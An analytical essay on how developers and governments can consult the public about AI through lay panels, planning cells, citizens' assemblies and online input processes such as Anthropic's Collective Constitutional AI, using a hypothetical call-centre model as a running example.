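The Danish guidelines told panels to seek the widest possible consensus and to include minority opinions only where the process revealed very wide differences. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the method, explains that members are supposed to reach a shared understanding through discussion, without bargaining or a majority vote. Critics doubt that this is always possible or desirable. Horst and Irwin discuss several, including the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks that conflict is unavoidable in democratic politics and that talk of consensus hides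 it. The researchers Felt and Wynne ask why agreement should be more useful to policymakers than a clear account of where people disagree.

A consensus report could hide disagreement on the call centre panel. Suppose nine members want the developer to build the model and six do not, but after a long night of drafting, all 15 sign a report saying that the developer should "support affected workers". The directors would read this as approval, and nobody would learn that six members had opposed the project.

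Seeking agreement has some merit. It makes members explain themselves to people they would otherwise outvote, and a report that everyone has signed is harder to dismiss as the work of one faction. Horst and Irwin want people to notice that expecting agreement is a political choice, though they don't reject consensus. Sclove argued that the method's value lies in informed judgement, even if the report ends in reasoned disagreement. The French panel showed that a report can record a split and remain coherent.

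Agreement may not give a panel more influence. Horst and Irwin report that Denmark's Council of Ethics, an expert body also meant to reach consensus, often failed to do so, and that politicians usually ignored its recommendations even when its members agreed. An organiser therefore loses little by letting any member write a dissent and holding a recorded vote on the main question after the discussion.

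### Framing and the authority of experts

A panel writes its own questions, but only after somebody else has chosen the subject and the briefing. In May 2003 the Danish Board held a conference on environmental economics, the practice of putting money values on things like clean air and wildlife. The government was already committed to it. Blok found that the briefing opened by assuming environmental economics would become more influential, and that the Board had deliberately avoided asking whether people were for or against it. The panel gave it qualified support. Blok doesn't accuse the Board of bias, but thinks the framing probably contributed to the result.

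*The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* similarly concludes, from a Swiss conference on electricity and the French one on crops, that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on how the organisers first frame the issue. For the call centre model, a briefing that begins "AI will soon handle most customer calls" presents the system as inevitable, when the panel should be able to consider whether anyone should build it. The oversight committee should let a critic of the project write part of the briefing and let the panel add subjects the organiser left out.

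Experts have another kind of power over the panel, because lay people can't check most of what they hear. The 2003 conference suggests that this power has limits. Nine of the 19 experts were economists, yet the panel wrote a sceptical report, complaining that environmental economists disagreed among themselves and took a "narrowly rational view of humans and the world". According to the project's coordinator, members lost some respect for the economists because they did not seem to listen. Some of the economists said the same about the members.

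Blok traces much of this scepticism to two witnesses, a natural scientist and an environmental sociologist. Both knew enough economics to challenge the economists on technical points. The sociologist proposed a discount rate of zero, which would count harm to future generations as heavily as harm today. The economists had to respond, and in doing so revealed how much they disagreed about the right rate. Parts of the sociologist's testimony reappeared almost word for word in the panel's report. The witnesses who spoke only about ethics had less influence.

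The economists' failure to persuade shows that a panel can resist the dominant experts, but it may do so by relying on other experts, which is a good reason to choose witnesses carefully. For the call centre panel, a philosopher who says that human contact matters will probably achieve less than an engineer who has built such systems and can explain why a test result is misleading. The list from which the panel chooses its witnesses has to include at least some critics like the engineer.

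### Fifteen people

Defenders of the method accept that such a small panel can't represent the population statistically. Hendriks describes the aim as diversity, and Sclove argued that the considered advice of 15 varied citizens is better than hearing from none, provided the panel can't make binding rules. This is a fair reason to consider the panel's arguments, but not to treat its vote as a measure of public opinion. If nine members favour the call centre model and six oppose it, nobody can infer that 60% of the country would favour it.

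One remedy is to run the same programme several times. In the early 1970s the German sociologist Peter Dienel developed planning cells, groups of about 25 randomly chosen people who meet for four days. Every cell follows the same timetable. Participants do most of their work in groups of five, which change for every task. A Bavarian project on consumer protection held 18 cells with 425 people in 2001 and 2002. Hendriks estimated that eight cells with about 200 people cost between $180,000 and $240,000, not much more than the most expensive consensus conference.

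If eight groups reach the same view separately, the result is unlikely to depend on one persuasive member. But the participants give up some control, because the sponsor and the organisers choose the topics and witnesses in advance, and the organisers combine the groups' answers into one report.

### Asking before choosing a project

Planning cells usually begin with an official who must choose among several options. Between 1982 and 1985, researchers used them to find out which of four energy scenarios West German citizens preferred. The evaluators thought the method worked well where people had local experience of the subject, but they disagreed about its use for national questions. In Spain's Basque region, planning cells helped resolve a dispute over a motorway.

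NASA tried something similar while it was still choosing between two designs for a robotic mission to an asteroid. The spacecraft could capture a small asteroid whole, or it could pick up a boulder from a larger one. In November 2014 a network of universities and science museums held two citizens' forums for the agency, one in Phoenix and one in Boston. Participants compared the designs and discussed what the mission should be for. NASA chose the boulder in March 2015 and abandoned the mission in 2017. It also had engineering reasons for its choice, so the choice alone doesn't show that the forums influenced it.

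NASA could explain two unbuilt spacecraft to lay people because each had a definite task and the differences could be shown in drawings. A developer can explain a model that replaces phone staff and one that drafts replies for them in much the same way. Hendriks warns that planning cells are less likely to succeed when the options are only yes or no, when opinion is highly polarised, or when some communities are much worse off than others. The problem with yes-or-no options is another reason to offer the call centre panel a choice of designs.

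### A panel that advises a company

A private developer can copy most of the procedure by paying for an independent organiser, an oversight committee, three meetings and a public hearing. The features most worth keeping are the panel's rights to write its own questions and choose its witnesses, because they stop the sponsor from deciding in advance what the members will discuss. When the French organisers tried to keep control, they lost the trust of the groups whose support they most needed. A developer that vetoes a hostile witness could lose trust in the same way.

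The Danish Board excluded people with a special interest in the topic. For the call centre panel, this rule would exclude every phone agent, so it needs changing unless a separate workers' panel sends witnesses to the public hearing.

The developer should also expect the panel to attach conditions to its answer. According to Marris and Joly, industry and campaigners in France were all waiting for a verdict for or against the crops, although earlier panels abroad had typically set out how the technology should be developed and controlled. A developer that needs to know whether to train a model has to ask the panel that question explicitly. In 1995, for example, the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* asked lay people, among other things, whether Denmark should allow the treatment. The call centre panel could state which of its conditions are essential, and whether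 it would still want the model if the developer failed to meet them.

The developer won't have the power to meet many of those conditions. The French panel could ask for labelling and liability laws because its report went to a parliament. A company can delay a release or pay for retraining, but it can't change employment law. The call centre panel should therefore address some recommendations to the directors and others to the government. The organiser should deliver the government recommendations to legislators while the decision is still open.

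If ministers ignore a panel, opposition members of parliament, who want the government to fail, can read its report aloud and ask why. Nobody on a company's board has that job, and the directors answer to shareholders, who may be glad to see an expensive recommendation dropped. The public hearing therefore matters more for a company than it did for the Danish parliament. Journalists, unions and regulators who have watched the panel at work will know what it asked for, and they are the closest thing the company has to an opposition. A developer that holds the whole conference in private loses their scrutiny.

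## Using a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is like a lay panel, but larger and slower. In OECD data up to 2019, the average assembly had about 90 members, who met for roughly 19 days over 11 months. A Danish consensus conference needed about 15 people and eight days. The OECD's average covers only six assemblies, because the OECD reserved the term for the biggest and longest processes. Most people use it more loosely. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, puts the OECD's count at almost 600 by November 2021, but that total includes many juries of 30 or 40 people who met for only a few days.

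Costs vary even more than sizes. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the British parliament convened in 2020, had 108 members and cost about £520,000, or under £5,000 a member. The French climate convention of 2019–20 had 150 members and cost more than €5 million, or over €33,000 a member. Most of the money pays for travel, hotels, facilitators and the members' time. An assembly at the French price would take about 3% of a developer's $200 million training budget.

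A vote in an assembly of 100 is more informative than a vote in a panel of 15. If the members were a perfectly random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for the assembly and about 25 for the panel. A margin of 10 points is still too wide to settle a close question, but a vote of 75 to 25 against the call centre model would be hard to attribute to chance in who was selected.

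An assembly also tends to have a stronger mandate than a Danish panel. A government or parliament usually convenes it, gives it a specific question and promises to respond, though the promise is rarely legally binding.

### From learning to voting

Members spend the first weekends learning. In the call centre case, independent academics would explain how a developer trains a model and what today's models can do on a call, and members could try one. An advisory group with both supporters and critics of the plan would check the briefing beforehand.

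Then the members hear from people who want a particular outcome. The developer, a phone agents' union, a charity for deaf callers and an economist might each speak for 15 minutes. A hundred people can't take turns to cross-examine a witness, so they sit at tables of seven or eight, each with a facilitator, and each table agrees on a question to ask. Members lose some control this way and, unlike members of a Danish panel, they usually have to accept most of the organisers' choice of witnesses.

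The discussion takes place at the same small tables, and organisers reshuffle the seating so that one forceful member doesn't sway the same people all year. Large assemblies also divide the work. The French convention split its members into five groups, on housing, food, transport, consumption and work, so most members studied only a fifth of the subject closely.

Finally, the members vote by ballot and the organisers publish the percentages, which makes opposition easier to see than in a consensus report. But the percentages can still overstate agreement. The French members voted on their proposals in bundles and rejected only one, a 28-hour working week. Most members had not worked on any given proposal, so the near-unanimity probably reflects some trust in the other groups as well as agreement.

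### Ireland

Irish assemblies have the best record of changing national law. The Convention on the Constitution, which first met in December 2012, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In April 2013, 79% of its members voted to allow same-sex marriage. Only a referendum can change the Irish constitution, so the government held one in May 2015, and 62% of voters said yes.

Parliament next set up an assembly of 99 citizens and no politicians, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. Between November 2016 and April 2017, it spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution then prohibited in almost all cases. In the assembly's ballots, 87% voted against keeping the constitutional clause as it stood, and 64% wanted the law to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report for several months, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 66%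 of voters chose to repeal the clause.

The 64% and 66% votes were on different questions, although supporters of assemblies like to compare them. Irish voters have also rejected ideas that came from assemblies. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% voted against lowering the minimum age for presidents, which the convention had also recommended. In March 2024 they rejected an amendment on the family by 68% and one on care by 74%. Both amendments followed from an assembly on gender equality, although the government had weakened the wording on care.

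Campaigners had fought over abortion in Ireland for more than 30 years before the citizens' assembly met, and they did most of the persuading in 2018. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation, and recommends studying enduring democratic publics instead. The Irish case partly supports that criticism. The assembly probably mattered most to cautious politicians, because they could point to 99 ordinary people who had studied the question and wanted more change than politicians had dared to propose.

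In Ireland, everybody knew beforehand where the citizens' assembly's report would go next. A company can copy that part of the arrangement, though not the referendum, since it can't hold one on its training run.

### The French climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron convened the French Citizens' Convention on Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven long weekends and made 149 proposals.

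Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. When the members reported in June 2020, he accepted 146 and refused three: a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, a 4% tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and parliament then weakened or dropped many of the proposals he had accepted.

Counts of the proposals adopted vary widely. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post in favour of governing AI through assemblies, puts the share now implemented in policy at more than 60%, or about 90 proposals. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged, or about 15 proposals, and had rejected more than half.

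The two figures describe different things. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. Parliament's 2021 law bans them only where the train takes under two and a half hours, which covers far fewer routes. One person will count that proposal as implemented, another as weakened, and a third as not adopted. Counts also depend on the date and on whether they include measures a minister has announced but that are not yet in force.

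The assembly's members met again in February 2021 to rate the government's response, and gave it 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals.

Macron could have avoided some of this by promising less. Nobody can honestly promise to adopt 149 proposals unchanged before seeing them, and a developer would be unwise to promise its assembly anything similar. The developer could instead ask a single question with three or four possible answers, and ask members to write down what would count as meeting each condition they attach. For example, "Pay for six months of training for every agent who loses a job" leaves much less room for argument than "Retrain the affected staff."

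### Assemblies on AI

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty residents chosen by lottery met for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss what part AI should play in Europe, and they gave the EU a report setting out broad principles. The panel came too late to shape the AI Act, the EU's central law on the subject, which negotiators had agreed on in December 2023. The report could still have influenced how the EU applied the law, but it is hard to trace any particular policy to it.

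Taiwan asked a narrower question in the same year. Fraudsters were using AI to fake celebrity endorsements in online adverts, and the government wanted to know how to respond without censoring the internet. Tang, then the digital minister, says officials texted 200,000 random numbers and picked 447 people to resemble the population. They deliberated in groups of ten, with AI acting only as a facilitator. An idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine.

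That July, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that made large platforms verify their advertisers. The government already wanted to act, so the assembly may have influenced the content of the law more than the decision to pass it. Requiring participants to convince nine others suits a problem like fraud, where almost everyone is on the same side. In the call centre case, a single caller who hates waiting on hold could block a proposal from the phone agent at the same table.

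More recent American efforts have been local or regional. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and Utah's Common Ground Panels on AI among the attempts to bring public input into policy. California opened its digital programme, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026 and reported participants' views on AI in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The governor's office says the recommendations will help guide policy. Participants selected themselves, so the programme was closer to an open call for comments than to a citizens' assembly.

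None of these bodies had to decide whether a developer should build a particular model. They considered how people should use AI and how governments should regulate it. One Californian came close by suggesting testing models for bias before release, but by then the developer has finished training. The decision to build didn't go to these bodies because governments convened them, and governments ask about things they control, such as advertising law. Only a developer, or a government with the power to stop one, can put that decision before an assembly.

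The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed a citizens' assembly, drawn from the whole world, that would replace OpenAI's appointed board or be added to it. Landemore described the idea in an interview-style account published by Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democratic institutions. The assembly could vote on a training run before the company ordered the chips. It would need to meet often, since boards make decisions all year, and its members would need access to commercial secrets.

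### Landemore's global consultation

Landemore has argued for some years that ordinary people should help govern AI. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) drew on a long tradition of participation that includes New England town meetings and village assemblies in India. By 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time to start with a global assembly that met in person. That August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a consultation in three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the last.

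A global consultation on AI would begin with AI companies using their own chatbots to ask people what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, so the companies can reach more people than any government. AI models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution within months, with separate results for each region. People from around the world would then discuss and correct the draft online, with help from AI facilitators. Finally, countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly convened by the UN would ratify, amend or replace the text.

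If powerful AI arrived sooner than expected, the world would at least have a draft of the constitution. Landemore does not expect any court to enforce it. It would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments break every day but campaigners can quote against them.

Landemore acknowledges three weaknesses in the first tier. Chatbot users do not represent humanity. The models that summarise their answers have their own biases. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, with some more secular or individualist than any society. The companies that own the models also have an interest in the result. Landemore replies that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and that later generations corrected them.

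The comparison with early constitutions is not very reassuring. Women in many countries waited more than a century for their exclusion to be corrected, which is too long for a draft meant to guide companies in the next two or three years. People who had no vote on the original constitutions also had to win their rights from those who did.

A powerful country's refusal would be a bigger problem. Landemore expects holdouts to lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips and computing power. That might persuade a middle-sized country, but it is much less of a threat to the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips and run many of the leading models.

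The most useful of Landemore's three questions before training is what AI should never be allowed to do, because a developer can still avoid building a capability at that stage. If hundreds of millions of people said that no machine should pretend to be human on the phone, the developer of the call centre model would have a clear limit. The developer would learn much less about whether to replace phone staff at all, since people would have to weigh jobs against waiting times, and a chatbot interview gives them no time to hear opposing views.

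### An assembly to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". More than a thousand of the industry's employees had already signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting a common pace.

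*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both developers and national governments.

They see American companies racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. The main argument against binding rules at home is the fear that China will win if America slows down, so ending the race with China would remove the best excuse for the race between companies.

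Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people think of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, and one leaves only for fear that another will. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

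Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. The table gives the value of each outcome to one developer.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer slows down | 10 | 0 |
| The developer races | 8 | 4 |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so the developer does better to slow down if *q* is above two-thirds. Good reason to believe that the rival will slow down too is therefore enough, without anyone forcing the developer. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better at every value of *q* and reassurance wouldn't help.

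More rivals make even the stag hunt harder. Suppose any one of five other developers can spoil the slowdown, and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is only 59%, below two-thirds.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance. Somebody has to verify what each developer is doing, and a witness whom every side believes has to report the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Landemore and Tang welcome this but don't think it is enough, because the developers engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply. This gives rival developers little reason to trust the results, and rival governments even less reason.

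### Would a verdict reassure a rival?

A citizens' assembly can recommend what developers should do, but it can't verify for itself what they are doing, which is what a developer worried about its rivals wants to know. A hundred lay people can't discover a secret training run, so they would have to rely on inspectors, just as the worried developer would. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, they sent their own inspectors to each other's bases rather than looking for a neutral witness.

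The assembly could still decide how fast is too fast, which inspectors can't do. At present each developer decides this for itself. If an outside body set one standard for everyone, inspectors would no longer be judging companies by the companies' own rules. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, similarly argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should accept, and later at judging whether institutions kept within the limits. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes dangerous information. For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly set the limits of official action in advance.

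The US and Chinese governments would also have to trust the assembly. Suppose it has 200 members, with about 35 from China to match China's share of the world's population. If the Chinese government runs the lottery there, Washington will suspect that it chose the members. If outsiders run it, Beijing may not let them in, and members who criticised their own government might have reason to worry about going home. Only about eight members would be American, so a US president who disliked the verdict could call it foreign interference.

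A deeper problem is that the governments may not be playing a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead, because an uncontrolled race could ruin the winner too. Someone who doubts that danger, or who thinks the prize for winning is enormous, will prefer racing alone to slowing down together. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that in November he said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Trump may have been bluffing, and he also allowed that guardrails were possible, but these statements do not suggest that he would slow down if other governments did.

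An assembly might change what governments want, because politicians care about voters, and voters might listen to people like themselves who had studied the evidence. But Hendrix found that in five polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and the administration rejected a slowdown anyway. A global assembly would make that opinion more considered and better publicized, but it would not add any American votes, and Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections.

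Tang seems to have recognized some of this difficulty. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, published eight days before the essay with Landemore, Tang (2026) argued that voluntary pledges would fail because whoever stopped first would fall behind. Tang's model was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer by setting dates for phasing out harmful chemicals. The treaty reassured companies that their competitors would have to switch too, but it did so through binding rules, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

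The proposal looks more promising for developers in the same country. Anthropic and OpenAI say they want a slower pace, both have agreed to inspection, and neither would have to trust a lottery run in another country to pick assembly members. They could sign a contract that adopted an assembly's standard and let the same evaluators report to both. Competition law might prevent this, since regulators tend to dislike agreements between rivals to hold back products, so the companies would probably need the government's permission. They would still have to worry about every developer that had not signed.

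Speed is a problem in any version. An assembly that took the OECD's average of 11 months would be too slow to judge each training run, but it could set a capability threshold. A national assembly would also do better to consider a general rule, such as whether and on what conditions any company may automate most of a country's phone work. That question is big enough to justify spending a year and several million euros, whereas a lay panel can handle one company's plan in a few months.

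### A citizens' track at the United Nations

A separate campaign wants public deliberation to have a regular place in international talks on AI. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (September 2024) put forward several designs for global deliberation, including a network of local dialogues with a common framework, and an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to discuss AI. Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (March 2025) argued that a global assembly could counter national rivalry over AI. A global assembly was then being set up, with climate as its first subject.

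The campaigners worked toward the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for July 2026. More than 50 people came to their first meeting in March, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes the submission they sent the UN in May. The campaigners launched the Citizens' Track on AI in Geneva on 7 July, at a roundtable held alongside the official talks.

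In the white paper *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies and colleagues ask the people who run international AI talks to create "docking points", fixed places in the process where officials hear and consider the results of public deliberations. They also ask funders to pay for local assemblies and the institutions that would connect them to the UN. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, which differ in length, recruitment and preparation. In September, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for the community assemblies, according to its website.

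The docking points address a weakness in the Austrian process, where the lay panel had no such place to take its report. But the community assemblies will vary widely in how they recruit people, so officials could learn about participants' reasons and experiences, but not how many people worldwide agree with them.

The UN has not yet visibly taken up the idea. The dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary were unequal access to AI, the capacity of poorer countries, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation among governments, companies and civil society. A citizens' track was not among them. The campaigners' next chances are the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the AI summit in Geneva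 the same year.

Even a successful track would influence developers only indirectly, because the UN does not decide who trains a model. A company could far more easily create its own docking point by setting aside an hour for the assembly's members to present their report at the board meeting where directors approve the chip order.

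## Gathering views from thousands online and training a model on them

AI developers have mostly consulted the public online, which is quicker and cheaper than holding in-person meetings that require hotels and facilitators. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, calls these exercises alignment assemblies. They ask people how AI models should behave or which risks matter most. Despite the name, participants often don't meet or talk to one another.

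The best-documented example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project carried out in 2023. Anthropic trained a model on the results, so readers can trace people's views into the model and see where staff made choices for them.

### From 1,002 people to 275 statements

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers also excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that spring, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. A similar filter for the call centre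 model would exclude many of the callers least comfortable with machines.

The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used a modified version of Polis, a free online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding any of their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. At ten seconds per vote, the average participant would have spent six to seven minutes voting.

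Staff wrote the first 21 statements as examples, because people in earlier trials had been confused without them. Seven of these came from the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Staff then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant from the statements that participants had added, and reworded unclear ones where they could. That left 275 statements.

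The researchers removed some statements, including "The AI should report illegal activity," which they considered irrelevant because no change to a constitution would enable the model to report anything. But a developer that is still planning a model can decide whether to give it a way to contact the police, so the participant's idea was irrelevant only because Anthropic asked for views so late.

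### Scoring agreement across groups

Staff chose statements using group-aware consensus, a scoring rule from Polis that favours statements every group supports. If they had simply kept the most popular statements, a large group could have outvoted a small one every time.

The software first places participants on a map, with people who voted alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees, and multiplies the shares together:

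score = (agree₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2)

Here agree₁ is the number of people in the first group who agreed with the statement, and votes₁ is the number in that group who voted on it, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. If three people in a group vote and all three agree, their rate is 4/5 instead of 100%. If nobody has voted yet, the rate is 1/2.

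Suppose a group of 800 and a group of 200 vote on two statements, and everyone votes on both.

| | Agreement in the group of 800 | Agreement in the group of 200 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 30% | 82% | 0.949 × 0.302 = 0.29 |
| Second statement | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.650 × 0.649 = 0.42 |

The first statement has far more support overall, but the second ranks higher because most people in both groups accept it.

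The rule protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group, and the software forms groups from voting patterns, not from data on jobs. A random sample of 1,000 might include only ten call centre workers, probably spread across both groups. Suppose 90% of each group agrees that a machine should handle every call it can, and all ten workers disagree. The statement would score 0.81, easily enough to have entered Anthropic's constitution. To see the workers' opposition, an organiser would have to recruit more of them and report their votes separately.

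Scores also depend on the number of groups. A statement that 65% of each group supports scores 0.42 with two groups but 0.27 with three, so an organiser should choose the grouping method before looking at the votes.

The estimates can also be imprecise. With 38,252 votes spread over 275 statements, each statement received at most 139 on average. If one group contained a fifth of the participants, its rate for a typical statement would be based on about 28 votes, and a true rate of 85% could easily come out between 72% and 98%, which is enough to move a statement across the cut-off.

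### From statements to a trained model

Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so staff took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. A statement needed support from about 85% of both groups to reach it, so neither statement in the table would have been included. Huang and colleagues chose 95 to make the two documents comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail. They acknowledge that other choices were possible, such as keeping every statement and giving the popular ones more weight in training.

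Staff then merged similar statements by hand and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This wording suits Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. Further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the judge picked.

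Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. Everything else was the same, including the pretraining data, the number of training steps and the prompts. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant the participants had no influence over any of them. The pretrained model already existed when Anthropic invited the participants.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

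### What the public's model did differently

The two models were about equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language, against 72.4% for the standard model, and 85.6% against 85.2% on school mathematics. On a test of social bias, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information, the public's model did better in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability.

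People who compared the models found them about equally helpful. They rated the standard model slightly more harmless, by a barely statistically significant margin equivalent to preferring it about 53% of the time. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a short memo for policymakers, describes the two models as equally harmless.

The difference in bias is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the public writes better constitutions than staff do. The experiment compared only two documents, and a staff member who wrote more about disability might have achieved the same result. Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. The experiment did show that a developer can use principles from the public without making its model less capable, so it can't reasonably refuse to use them on those grounds.

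When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. But the public's model declined political questions more often, in line with the participants' request for impartiality. As a result, its answers matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the standard model's, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group.

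Huang and colleagues found that participants mostly agreed with one another, and suggested that public input might overcome partisan divisions. This is too hopeful, because people readily agree that an AI should be respectful but may disagree about what that means when an angry customer demands a refund. The researchers recognise that vague principles can hide such disagreement. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, rather than asking participants whether, for example, honesty should come before kindness.

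The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company said it had added a principle from this research, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### Seven other programmes, and what they changed

Other developers and two governments have collected views from large numbers of people. The table lists the main programmes since 2022, with Meta's three forums in one row.

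| Programme | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's community forums, 2022–24 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, then more than 1,000 at each of two later forums | Discussed bullying in virtual reality, then chatbots, in small groups online |
| OpenAI's risk survey, 2023 | Members of the American public | Ranked their worries about AI |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Tried out ways of collecting public input |
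| Taiwan's alignment assembly, 2024 | 447 people | Discussed fraudulent adverts in groups of ten |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked a model's possible answers |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Talked to an AI interviewer |
| Engaged California, 2026 | More than 2,700 Californians | Filled in questionnaires or joined live discussions |

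OpenAI's risk survey came closest to a decision about whether a model should go ahead. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes it as the first pilot of the Collective Intelligence Project's alignment assemblies, in June 2023. Participants produced a ranked list of risks, which was supposed to inform how developers test models and when they release them. Such a list would have some force if a developer promised not to release a model until it had tested for the public's five greatest worries. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI testing a model differently or holding one back because of the 2023 list.

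OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants gave each team $100,000 to build and test a way of consulting people about AI, not to make decisions. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it never led to anything close to what OpenAI could have done with its reach. OpenAI later set up a small team to continue the work, a modest result for a programme meant to find democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave.

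Meta gave its participants much more time to think. It worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which usually asks people the same questions before and after they read a briefing, talk in small groups and question experts. This shows how opinions change with information, which a Polis vote can't. The two forums on generative AI covered questions such as whether chatbots should be open with users about what they are, how they should handle cultural differences and how long they should keep people's data. Landemore describes the forums as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution. She is probably right that the company can easily praise a forum and then ignore it if the forum has no fixed place in its decisions.

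The Taiwanese assembly had the clearest result, since parliament passed a law on fraudulent adverts within months. It was also the only one of the seven whose organiser could propose legislation on the exact question people had discussed, which probably matters more than the software.

### OpenAI's 2025 study

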